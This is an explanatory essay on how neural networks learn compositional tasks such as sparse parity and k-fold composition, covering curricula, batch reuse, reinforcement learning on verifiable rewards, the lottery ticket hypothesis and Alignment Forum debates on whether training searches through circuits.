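Parity is an unusual task, and a shallow network can compute it. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that looks more like reasoning. Suppose you tell a language model that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then ask when John plays. To answer, the model has to combine these facts with one you didn't mention, which is that quarterbacks play football.

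The k-fold composition task turns this into a long chain. There are N items and k hidden shuffles of them, π₁ to π_k, which the network must learn. Each input supplies k more shuffles, σ₁ to σ_k, and a starting item x. The answer is

σ_k(π_k( … σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) … ))

A learner that knows every hidden shuffle except one, and guesses that one at random, is right on average one time in N, which is no better than chance. As in sparse parity, knowing almost all of the solution may not improve accuracy at all.

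Wang and colleagues proved that any statistical-query learner that sees only the full k-fold task needs either N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance as small as N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) means at least a fixed multiple of k. By the usual conversion from tolerance to examples, a learner that makes only polynomially many queries needs N^Ω(k) examples. With unlimited computing time, about k · N · log N examples would be enough.

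A curriculum that starts with short chains removes the exponential growth in training requirements. The network is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with log₂(k) + 1 layers. Each step in a chain is one hidden shuffle followed by one given shuffle. The network trains first on chains of one step, then on chains of two, four, eight and so on, so each new layer only has to join two chains that the layer below already computes. About k⁴ · N⁶ examples are then enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

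The order in which the network sees the chains matters little. The same number of examples is enough if chains of all these lengths are mixed together from the beginning. Until a layer works, its output is uniform and carries no information, so the layers above it get almost no gradient. The layers therefore learn in order, from lowest to highest, even when the training data is not ordered.

In experiments with five items, a five-layer transformer learned 16-step chains perfectly when trained with a curriculum. Wang and colleagues also trained more standard transformers on four-step chains. One trained on a mixture of one-, two- and four-step chains learned the task, but one trained only on four-step chains did not.

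This is strong support for the claim that splitting a task makes it easier to learn, but much of the splitting came from the training data, which included correct answers for the intermediate chains. Ordinary data may not include such answers. The proof also fixes some of the weights in advance so that each layer passes its result to the right place, so it doesn't show whether a network that learned all its weights would divide the task as neatly between layers. And a polynomial can still be large, since k⁴ · N⁶ is already about a billion for 16 steps and five items.

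### Ways around the bounds

Sparse parity is easy for an algorithm that looks at individual examples instead of averages. Let cᵢ be 1 if position i is hidden and 0 otherwise. If the string 1011 has an odd label, c₁ + c₃ + c₄ must be odd. Each example gives one such equation, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden positions from about n independent equations. For 100-bit strings, this takes roughly a million operations, however many positions are hidden.

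This works only if the labels are correct. If one label in ten is wrong, only about one in 38,000 sets of 100 equations is free of errors. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm learns noisy sparse parity in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. So gradient descent is needlessly slow on clean data, but the known alternatives face much the same growth in running time when the data is noisy.

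Even on clean data, the bounds depend on the type of network. Barzilai and Shamir cite earlier work in which SGD learned parities efficiently by training a highly artificial network. They also warn that the statistical-query model can be too pessimistic, because it allows worst-case errors in the replies, whereas the noise in real training is random.

Using the same examples more than once, as engineers normally do, can also reduce the amount of training needed. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) studied this with inputs drawn from a bell curve in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. One of their targets was z³ − 3z, where z is the component of a 5,000-number input along a hidden direction. Its leap is 3, because on such data the definition also counts powers. The target has no correlation with z, so training on fresh examples made no progress. When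 the network reused a batch of 15,000 examples, it began to align with the hidden direction after two steps.

Repetition helps because the first step leaves some information about the labels in the weights. When training reuses the same examples, the network in effect responds to a transformed version of each label, such as its cube. The average of z times the label is 0, but the average of z times the cube of the label is 324, so the hidden direction becomes detectable. This result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues about how much repetition could save.

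Repeating batches doesn't make sparse parity easier to learn, though, because transforming the labels adds no information. A parity label is always +1 or −1, so cubing it leaves it unchanged, and any other transformation can only rescale or shift the two values. Dandi and colleagues also found that some symmetrical targets stay hard even with repeated batches. For targets with a single hidden direction, *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives a gradient-based method that needs only about as many examples as the statistical-query lower bound requires, so no statistical-query method can do much better.

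Gradient descent makes quick progress on many smoother targets from the start. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that a two-layer network can learn typical polynomials of a few hidden directions from about d examples, in about d² time. The network learns all the directions in one phase of training. The proof requires each direction to give its own signal in the data, and it excludes targets where some directions become detectable only after the network has learned others. Gradient descent can therefore learn several pieces at once if each gives a signal from the start, so partial credit doesn't always make a network learn one piece at a time.

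The most important assumption behind the parity bounds may be that every bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) proves that when the inputs have a random bias instead, a two-layer network can, with high probability, learn any function of a few bits, including parities, from about d² examples.

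Suppose every bit is +1 three-quarters of the time, so that its average is 0.5. With three hidden positions, the covariance between the label and a single hidden bit is 0.5² × (1 − 0.5²), or about 0.19. For any other bit it is zero. A learner can now find the hidden positions separately, because the biased bits give it partial credit that the task didn't offer before. The covariance still shrinks as the number of hidden positions grows, to about 0.0015 with ten of them, but it no longer shrinks as the strings get longer.

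Text and images are very different from uniformly random bits. Real data may therefore contain many small signals that help gradient descent learn a computation that, in theory, seems to have to be learned all at once. So we can't tell from a computation's size alone whether gradient descent had to assemble it from pieces.

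## Experiments in which smaller skills make a larger one learnable

The most direct way to test whether splitting a task helps is to add its parts to the training data as separate, easier tasks. Parity suits this test because a large parity splits exactly into smaller ones.

### Several parities at once

Eric Michaud and colleagues introduced a task called multitask sparse parity in 2023. Each input starts with a few control bits, exactly one of which is on, and that bit determines which parity the network must compute from the remaining bits. For example, if the first control bit is on, the answer might be the parity of the bits at positions 3, 8 and 20. The network is trained on several sparse parity problems at once and gets credit for each one it solves.

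Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trained a two-layer network on five of these skills, each of which depended on 3 positions out of 32. In one experiment the first skill came up about 13 times as often as the fifth. The network learned the skills in order of frequency, with a fairly sudden jump for each. This formula describes the jumps:

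fraction of a skill learned by time T = 1 / (1 + C · e^(−c·p·T))

Here p is the skill's share of the training examples, and C and c are the same for every skill, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a network with a single skill, and the formula then predicted when each of the five skills would appear.

The network does learn one skill at a time here, but the skills don't combine into a larger one. The formula treats each skill as independent of the others, so five unrelated circuits would also fit it.

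### One large parity made from four small ones

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark changed the task so that several control bits can be on at once, and called it compositional multitask sparse parity. Samples are atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are. The answer to a composite sample is the parity of the bits at all the positions assigned to the control bits that are on.

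Their main experiment used 64 task bits and four atomic tasks, each with its own four positions. The composite task therefore had 16 hidden positions. If z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ are the four atomic answers, written as +1 or −1, the composite answer is

z₁ · z₂ · z₃ · z₄

There are about 4.9 × 10^14 ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but 635,376 ways to choose four. A learner that could test the four small parities separately would have to check about 2.5 million sets in total, roughly 190 million times fewer.

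Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal amounts of data from all five tasks. The networks had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 128 units each. Within 2 × 10^9 samples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, and most of those needed fewer than 2 × 10^8. None of 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within 2 × 10^9 samples.

The difference is larger than the total sample counts suggest, because only a fifth of the mixed data was composite. A network that succeeded after 2 × 10^8 samples had seen about 40 million composite examples, while the networks trained only on composite examples failed after seeing 50 times as many.

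Michaud and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that the networks may have worked out the four small parities in the first hidden layer and multiplied them in the second. The effect of depth gives this some support. With a single hidden layer of 128 units, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task, and they took much longer. Extra units didn't make up for the missing layer. With one layer of 361 units, which gives a network about as many weights as the two-layer version, 16 of 40 succeeded.

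But those shallow networks are also a problem for the explanation, because many of them learned a task that no network learned from composite samples alone, even though they have no second hidden layer in which to combine finished answers. Some of the benefit of the broader data must therefore come from something other than composition, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

The leap measure of Abbe and colleagues suggests that the atomic tasks may help by revealing which positions matter. A product of 16 unknown positions has leap 16. Once the atomic tasks have revealed all 16, the composite product introduces no new positions, so the largest leap is about 4. Under the conjectured formula, ignoring constants, this cuts the number of steps from 64^15, or about 10^27, to 64^3, or about 260,000. Knowing the positions would also help a shallow network, even if it had to learn the 16-way product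 from scratch. The experiment shows that smaller tasks can make a larger one learnable, but not how much of the gain comes from reusing the smaller solutions.

Michaud and colleagues also call the task "fairly contrived". They point out that developers don't need to train self-driving cars on a broad collection of text first, which shows that many real skills can be learned from narrow data. Because the bits are uniformly random, this experiment probably shows the effect near its strongest.

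### What pruning found inside the networks

The same paper then examined networks trained on six atomic tasks, with three positions each, and two composite tasks. One composite combined tasks 0, 1 and 2, and the other combined tasks 3, 4 and 5. The two groups of tasks shared no positions. If learning from small pieces produces separate parts in a network, those parts should be easy to see here.

The connections looked dense, with no obvious structure. Michaud and colleagues removed each hidden unit in turn and measured how much the loss changed on each task. Some units mattered for most of the tasks, including tasks from both families.

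Next, they tried to remove one family and keep the other. They deleted the units that mattered least for the composite of tasks 0, 1 and 2, then trained the network on that composite alone for another 1,000 steps. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery must rely on circuitry that survived the pruning. They pruned as much as they could while still being able to recover the first composite. In many networks, a little training could still partly restore the second composite, which they had been trying to remove.

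The result depended heavily on the random starting weights. In some networks the two families were separate enough that aggressive pruning for one reliably destroyed the other. The networks had learned the same tasks from the same kind of data, so neither the tasks nor the order of learning determines whether the finished parts are separate.

A penalty on the weights made a clear difference. Michaud and colleagues grouped together all the weights going into and out of each unit and added this to the loss:

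λ · Σ (over units) √(sum of the squares of that unit's weights)

The square root matters because an ordinary penalty on squared weights pushes a unit's weights less as they shrink, so they seldom reach zero. With the root, the push stays constant, so a unit that contributes too little tends to lose all its weights. After 10,000 steps with this penalty, the connections were sparse, the network tolerated much more pruning, and retraining could no longer restore the second composite at any level of pruning.

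This is weaker evidence for hidden modules than it may appear. During those 10,000 steps, the network trained only on the composite of tasks 0, 1 and 2, so nothing in its training rewarded keeping anything else. The penalty separated the two families by erasing one of them rather than by sorting them into two working groups of units.

The paper's results support one step of the search argument and count against another. Networks that got no credit for the parts stalled, and most networks that did get it succeeded, as step 3 predicts for gradient descent. But the parts often didn't remain visible afterwards, contrary to step 4, even in a small network with a task designed to have parts. The likely reason is that the loss depends only on the network's answers. A circuit lowers the loss as soon as it works, whether it has its own units or shares them with five others, and later training can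 spread it across more units without raising the loss.

A defender of step 4 could fairly reply that the pruning method was crude, since it removed whole units one by one in order of importance. Michaud and colleagues say that a more sophisticated method might do better. The circuits could also be separate in a way that doesn't correspond to individual units, as the idea of superposition suggests.

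### Learning the whole without using the parts

A network may not build on the parts even when they are in the training data. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) studied a version of the task in which small parities feed into one another through NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 only if both inputs are 1.

Knowing one of two random bits helps predict their NAND but not their parity. Suppose a task's answer is the NAND of a private parity, which no other task uses, and a parity that many tasks share. A network that has learned neither parity can only predict that the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit). Once it has learned the private parity, it can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0 and has an even chance otherwise, so the average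 uncertainty falls to exactly 0.5 bits. Learning the shared parity as well removes the rest. Minniti and colleagues observed these stepwise drops in training, including a plateau near 0.5 bits.

To predict what a network learns first, they derived an approximate rule:

time to learn a computation ∝ (difficulty given what the network already knows) / (share of examples that need it)

Under this rule, a network can learn a combined task before it learns the part that the task builds on. Suppose that learning the combined task directly is three times as difficult as learning the part. If both appear equally often in the data, the network learns the part first. If the combined task appears five times as often, learning it directly takes three-fifths as long as learning the part, so the network learns the combined task first.

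In the experiments, when the combined tasks were 1.1 times as common as the tasks they built on, the networks learned the simpler tasks first. When the combined tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them before the simpler ones. Only the frequencies had changed. The evidence that the networks learned these combined tasks directly comes from the order of learning and the shape of the loss over three runs, not from tracing circuits. But it's a good reason not to assume that a network reuses a part just because the part was available and easy to learn.

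Real language models tend to learn simpler tasks before the tasks that combine them. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple and composite tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models mostly learned composite tasks after their components, and the order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. We would expect this if the models built composites from components. However, composite tasks are also usually harder, so they might come later even if the models learned each task separately.

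### Examples of the parts in a prompt

Language models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is in-context learning. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, tested whether examples of the parts help there too. They trained small transformers on sequences of worked examples in arithmetic that wraps round at 59. The hard task was

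y = b^(a^x)

where a and b are hidden numbers that change from prompt to prompt. If a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, then a^x is 8, and 6^8 is 1,679,616, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 59.

Lee and colleagues trained some models on prompts that gave ten examples of a^x, then ten of b^x, and finally four of the hard task. Other models saw the same kinds of examples in the same overall proportions, but never examples of both the simpler tasks and the hard task in one prompt. Lee and colleagues then tested both groups on combinations of a and b that had not appeared in training. The models with a curriculum in the prompt made far fewer errors on the first hard question, before they had seen any example of the hard task. The other models had no examples to work from at that point. They improved with more examples but levelled off at a higher error rate.

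The curriculum models depended on the parts. They failed when the examples of a^x and b^x used different values of a and b from the hard task. Lee and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. The classifiers could recover b and the intermediate exponent while the model worked on the hard task, most accurately around the fifth and sixth of its eight layers.

But the proportions mattered a lot. With four examples of each part and 16 of the hard task, the models learned to infer the hard task from its own examples before they had learned the parts. Later they used the parts mainly for the first hard question, when they had not yet seen any examples of the hard task. The strategy shifted gradually between the two extreme mixes of examples, so these networks could be partly compositional.

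The network also can't simply pass its answer from the small task to the next step, because powers wrap round at 59 but their exponents wrap round at 58. At x = 6 and a = 2, the answer to the small task, a^x, is 64 − 59 = 5, but the hard task needs the exponent 64 − 58 = 6. The network can reuse what it has inferred about a, but has to do a slightly different calculation with it. The classifiers show that the network contains this information, but not that it uses one circuit for both tasks, and Lee and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

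### Rewards for the final answer only

Many developers now train language models on mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. These experiments show when a learner can find a combination of written steps, but they don't show whether the network's circuits are modular, since a network that isn't modular could also write clearly separated steps.

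Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyzed a simplified model that already has all the skills it needs and only has to choose the right one at each step. Whether training reinforces a choice depends on the ratio

ρ = (chance of success if the model makes this choice) / (chance of success if it doesn't)

If ρ is above 1, the choice becomes more likely on average, and if it is below 1, less likely. A correct step therefore gets partial credit if it raises the odds of a correct ending. Barzilai and colleagues proved that when ρ for the right choice is clearly above 1 at every step, the number of training rounds grows only with the square of the number of steps. For example, if a wrong step halves the chance of success, ρ is at least 2 for a chain of any length.

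Parity again has almost no partial credit. When the model reads d bits and chooses whether to include each one, the guaranteed advantage of a right choice over a wrong one is only 1/2^(d−1), or about two in a million for 20 bits.

A weak starting model can also get stuck on a task with just two choices. In one example, choosing option 1 twice always earns the reward, choosing option 2 twice earns it for half of the prompts, and mixing them never does. If the model picks option 1 with probability p each time, picking option 1 first succeeds with probability p, and picking option 2 first succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Option 1 is the better first choice only if p is above one-third. Below that, training settles on always choosing option 2, which succeeds 50% of the time.

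Easier examples can supply the missing advantage. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two chains of n points each. The model starts somewhere on one chain and must name the point at the end of that chain. At first it moves almost at random, with a slight tendency to go forwards and some chance of jumping to the other chain. With a 10% chance of jumping per move, it would make 50 moves without a jump only about once in 200 attempts. After a jump, the model is about equally likely to end on either chain, so the reward gives almost no information about whether going forwards was a good idea. The reward is much more informative when the model starts near the end, because it has fewer chances to jump.

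Ran-Milo and colleagues proved, for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions, that training succeeds in time proportional to about n² if a fixed share of the examples have such easy starts. If every start is far from the end, the model stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on systems of equations at difficulty levels up to 15. Training only on level 15 gave 52.9% accuracy at that level, while spreading the training evenly over levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. Training evenly on levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6% at level 15, but training only on very easy problems failed.

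These results fit the idea that easy pieces should come first, but practising the pieces is not always enough. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained language models either on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations improved those operations but carried over poorly to sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was largest when the model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. On these tasks, models trained on single operations did those operations almost perfectly, but their performance on the full task fell to nearly zero as it grew longer.

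Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. A model that gets 98% of single operations right will complete 30 in a row only about 55% of the time. He and colleagues add that long sequences involve situations that single operations rarely or never do, such as keeping track of several results at once. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics, where reinforcement learning greatly improved separate skills but seldom helped with problems that needed two of them together.

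Yet the language models that practised sequences had no separate practice on the pieces, whereas the parity networks failed completely without it. This is probably because the parity networks started with random weights, while the language models could already perform the single operations reasonably well and mostly lacked the ability to combine them.

A model may need only a little practice at combining skills before it can learn to combine more of them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if the model had earlier seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part alone. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that training on two-part problems also helped with three-part ones. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems,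 compared with 40% after the same kind of training on ordinary problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on arithmetic puzzles could recombine familiar subproblems in arrangements they hadn't practised, although they mastered shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones.

*Select and Improve* notes a conflict with an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. But in most of the experiments in this section, the model also had to learn how to combine the smaller skills, and it needed partial credit for that too.

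## Lottery tickets and the parallel search in wide networks

How long a search takes depends partly on how many candidates the learner can work on at once. A wide network may have thousands of units in a layer, each with its own random starting weights, and gradient descent adjusts all of them at every step. If a few units happen to start close to something useful, training only has to improve them. The lottery ticket hypothesis is the best-known version of this idea.

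### The original hypothesis

Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. The small networks that remain usually learn poorly if retrained from new random weights. But Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that these networks can learn well if they start from the random weights they had before the original network was trained.

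Suppose a network with starting weights θ₀ reaches its lowest loss on held-back examples after j training steps, with test accuracy a. A mask m is a list of 0s and 1s, one for each weight, where 0 means that the weight is deleted for good. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which the smaller network, trained from m × θ₀, reaches its lowest loss after j′ steps with test accuracy a′, where

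j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a

and the mask keeps far fewer weights than the original network has. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

They found tickets by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
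5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the network is small enough.

Seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights, and fifteen leave about 3.5%. These were the results for Lenet, a small network with 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits:

| Weights left | Compared with the full network |
|---|---|
| 21.1% (about 56,000) | Reached its lowest loss 38% sooner |
| 13.5% (about 36,000) | More than 0.3 percentage points more accurate |
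| 3.6% (about 9,600) | About as fast and as accurate |

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the connections of each ticket but gave them new random weights. These networks became less accurate than the full network when 21.1% of the weights were left, whereas the tickets matched its accuracy until only 2.9% were left. On a harder task, classifying small photographs, some tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full network and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

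The tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so their advantage was a good starting point for learning rather than a solution already present before training.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training of the full network finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets. They said they had not tested this conjecture. The search argument depends on something like it, but the pruning experiments support only the lottery ticket hypothesis.

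### Larger networks need some training first

The method soon failed on several larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned standard image classifiers and reset the remaining weights to their starting values. The pruned ResNet-20 was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network, and no more accurate than a network with the same connections and new random weights. Tickets also failed for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which are much larger.

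The solution was to reset the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, which researchers call rewinding. Rewinding to step 500, 0.8% of the way through training, was enough for the pruned ResNet-20 to match the full network. For ResNet-50, the point was 5.5% of the way through.

To find out what changes in those early steps, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same point, with the data in different random orders. They tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between those of the two trained copies. If the error rises along that line, the copies are in different valleys of the loss landscape. Heavily pruned networks matched the full network only when both copies ended up in the same valley. Lenet passed this test from its random starting weights, but the larger networks passed it only after some training.

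So in larger networks, lucky starting weights are not enough, and the full network has to train for a while before a small part of it can continue alone. More recent work still relies on this early training. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) describes rewinding to an early point in training as the more stable method, especially for deeper networks. It has also proved difficult to identify the right weights near the start without repeated training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes this as a problem that earlier methods had left open, and proposes a faster method.

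### Pruning without training the weights

A stronger version of the hypothesis involves no weight training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, froze a network's random weights and gave each one a score. The network used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. Gradient descent adjusted the scores, raising a weight's score if including that weight would help reduce the loss.

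A Wide ResNet-50 with random weights contained a subnetwork that classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, matching a fully trained ResNet-34 of about the subnetwork's size. The subnetwork had 20.6 million weights, 30% of the total, all still at their initial random values. Training the whole Wide ResNet-50 in the usual way gave 78.1% accuracy.

The explanation begins with the number of subnetworks. If each has a tiny chance q of being good enough, and we treat S subnetworks as independent, the chance that none of them is good enough is

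(1 − q)^S

which approaches zero as S grows. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) established that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network. Later work by Pensia and colleagues greatly reduced the size required. As *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) summarizes it, the random network has to be only twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target's size. A modest surplus is enough because each extra weight doubles the number of possible selections. Twenty random numbers have more than a million subsets, so the sum of one of them is likely to be very close to any moderate target.

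These proofs show that a good subnetwork exists, but not that it is easy to find. There are roughly 2^60,000,000 ways to keep 30% of the weights in a Wide ResNet-50. Ramanujan and colleagues needed gradient descent to choose among them, and used it to set the mask instead of the weights.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, extended this to machine translation. They used one set of random weights for every layer of a transformer and gave each layer its own mask. With word representations taken from a trained model, the masked network reached 98% of a trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% on another. The same weights can therefore take part in different computations, depending on which other weights are present, so it is risky to treat every useful subnetwork as a separate part.

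### Width as parallel search

Sparse parity gives a clearer picture of how width helps, because we know exactly what the network has to find. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, derived a version of the statistical-query bound that also takes account of the number of weights and the chance of success. With k hidden positions in an n-bit string, gradient descent can fail completely if

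(weights × training steps) / (τ² × chance of success) ≤ ½ · C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k positions, and τ is again the tolerance, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. A learner can therefore use less data if the network is larger, training runs for more steps, or a higher failure rate is acceptable.

There are 2,118,760 possible sets of five positions in 50 bits. There are about 537 million sets of eight, or 253 times as many as sets of five, and about 1,180 times as many sets of nine as sets of five. So if everything else stays the same, a thousand times as many weights can make up for at most three extra positions. Width can make a larger jump feasible, but the amount of search required still rises steeply with the size of the jump.

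To see how extra units help, suppose each unit starts with two nonzero incoming weights at random positions. With five hidden positions among 50, the chance that both weights land on hidden positions is 10 in 1,225, or about 0.8%. The chance that at least one unit starts this way is 56% in a network with 100 units, and it is almost certain with 1,000. Training then has to find only three more positions for that unit, and the slope at those positions is about as strong as it would be for a smaller parity.

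Edelman and colleagues proved a version of this for even k. If each unit starts with an even number s of large weights, where s is less than k, then one training step produces a subnetwork that approximately computes the parity, given enough units and examples. Ignoring constants, it needs

(n/k)^s units and (n/k)^(k − s − 1) examples

Multiplying the number of examples by the number of units gives (n/k)^(k − 1), whatever the value of s. With a larger s, the parallel search therefore needs fewer examples but proportionally more units.

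They also trained about 200,000 networks, each with 10 to 100,000 units. Wider networks succeeded more often and learned from datasets too small for narrow ones. Barak and colleagues had found that extra width speeds up training only to a point, but they gave the network fresh examples at every step. When data is limited, it matters more whether some units happen to need fewer examples than the rest.

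### The parity ticket experiment

Edelman and colleagues then tested whether the units that ended up important had started with favorable weights. They trained a network of 100 units, each starting with two nonzero incoming weights, to compute the parity of five positions in a 50-bit input. After training, they kept only the five units with the largest weights, reset them to their starting weights, and trained them again several times, using different random examples each time.

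The five units performed poorly at first but improved quickly. When the researchers gave them new random starting weights, the large majority of runs failed to improve this way. The five units kept succeeding even as the data changed, so their advantage must have come largely from their original starting weights.

This is good evidence that width can supply lucky starting points. A 100-unit network contains about 75 million different groups of five units, while a five-unit network contains only one. But the experiment is small, and the starting weights were unusually sparse, which makes some units much luckier than others. Computing only part of the parity also doesn't help predict the label, so the ticket is all five units together, and the network has to find them in one step. Parallel search therefore helped the network find a larger piece rather than build the answer from smaller ones.

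### Alignment, unlocking and racing

The experiment does not show how training turns a lucky start into a large difference between units. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) explains this in three stages for networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes.

In the first phase, alignment, each unit's incoming weights turn towards a direction that helps separate the classes. The direction depends on the examples that switch the unit on, so units that respond to similar examples turn the same way. The weights hardly grow, and the loss barely changes.

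Growth then "unlocks" as a unit gets close to its target direction. Let δ be the remaining angle, and let a be the length of the unit's incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. While the loss is still high, a grows approximately as

a(t) ∝ e^(c · cos(δ) · t)

where t is training time and c is the same for all units with the same target. Suppose one unit is 26 degrees from the target and another is 60 degrees away, so that their cosines are about 0.9 and 0.5. By the time the first has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown only about 46-fold.

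The fastest-growing units then reduce the error on the examples they respond to. This shrinks the gradients for every unit with the same target, so the slower units stop growing before they catch up. Their weights stay small, and magnitude pruning removes them.

Pinson tested this with 250 units and 200 photographs, putting aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. When the starting weights were very small, a unit's starting angle largely predicted its final size. After training, merging units that pointed in almost the same direction left 150 units and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With starting weights of a more usual size, merging harmed the network, although the early angles still correlated with final size. The exponential pattern was weaker still with 2,000 photographs.

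This account is closer to the search argument than the original lottery idea, because several races can run in one network at once. In a simpler task with four clusters of data, four groups of units aligned at different speeds, and the loss fell in four steps. Each group dealt with a different part of the data, much as if training had found four small pieces. But Pinson describes such groups in general as overlapping, and their target directions can change later in training. More complex data also needs more directions, which leaves fewer units for each race and makes the network harder to prune. The theory covers only one hidden layer, so it doesn't show whether later layers would reuse what each group computes.

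### Does training search through circuits at all?

Several writers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, have tried to use these results to explain training in general. Jacob Cannell argues that a large network holds an ensemble of candidate circuits that share many parts. Gradient descent improves all the circuits in parallel and computes each shared part only once. In Cannell's view, this makes gradient descent exponentially faster than a program search that tests every candidate separately. Pruning then extracts one of the best circuits.

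Sharing parts between chains saves computation. A network with five layers and ten alternative parts in each would contain 100,000 chains that use one part per layer, but running it would mean computing only 50 parts. However, the network produces one combined output, not a separate score for each chain, so if a part helps in only one of the 100,000 chains, its benefit may be too faint to detect. The parity bound illustrates this problem because it depends on the number of weights, not the number of subnetworks. Those 75 million groups of five units don't amount to 75 million separate guesses, even though they far outnumber the 2.1 million possible sets of hidden positions.

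Cannell's argument works best for parts that help in many combinations, because those parts get a clear signal from the start. If training works this way, it would favour reusable parts. But the ticket experiments don't test this, because they didn't measure whether different circuits share a part.

In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) doubts a popular version of the hypothesis, which holds that some subnetwork is already decent at the task before training, and that training strengthens it while weakening the others. Wentworth finds it plausible that a random network contains simple edge detectors, but not that one of its units reliably detects dogs. There are far too many possible circuits of that size for a network to contain most of them by chance.

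On this view, the strong version of the hypothesis does not support the popular one, because deleting connections changes what the remaining units compute. Wentworth imagines a network with many connections between every pair of units, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By choosing which connections to keep, someone could turn it into any circuit with the same number of units. It would be odd to say that the circuit had been in the network all along. One commenter compared this to the sculptor's remark that the statue is already inside the stone.

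Wentworth proposes a different set of tickets. If training changes the weights only slightly, from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, the network's output is approximately

f(x, θ₀) + Δ · df/dθ(x, θ₀)

The tangent space is the set of functions that this formula can produce as Δ varies. According to Wentworth, these functions are the real lottery tickets, and training picks one that fits the data. The evidence is that the weights of very large networks often move very little during training, and that this approximation then predicts the networks' behaviour well. The post opens with a warning that Wentworth isn't confident enough to bet against an expert.

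This would count against the search argument. In the tangent space, each weight changes the output by a fixed amount per unit it moves. Training would only have to solve linear equations, so it would never assemble later parts from earlier ones. A commenter called interstice objected that the tangent-space approximation can't explain how networks learn new features, because it treats what each unit computes as unchanging. The commenter also noted that methods based on the approximation usually do somewhat worse than real networks, and that researchers had mostly tested them on fairly easy problems.

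Results on sparse parity support this objection. Edelman and colleagues point out that a learner restricted to fixed features needs on the order of n^k examples to learn a parity, however large the network is. Their wide networks learned parities from far fewer examples, so the networks' features must have changed during training. Tangent-space learning therefore can't be the general explanation, though it may describe some very wide networks on easier tasks.

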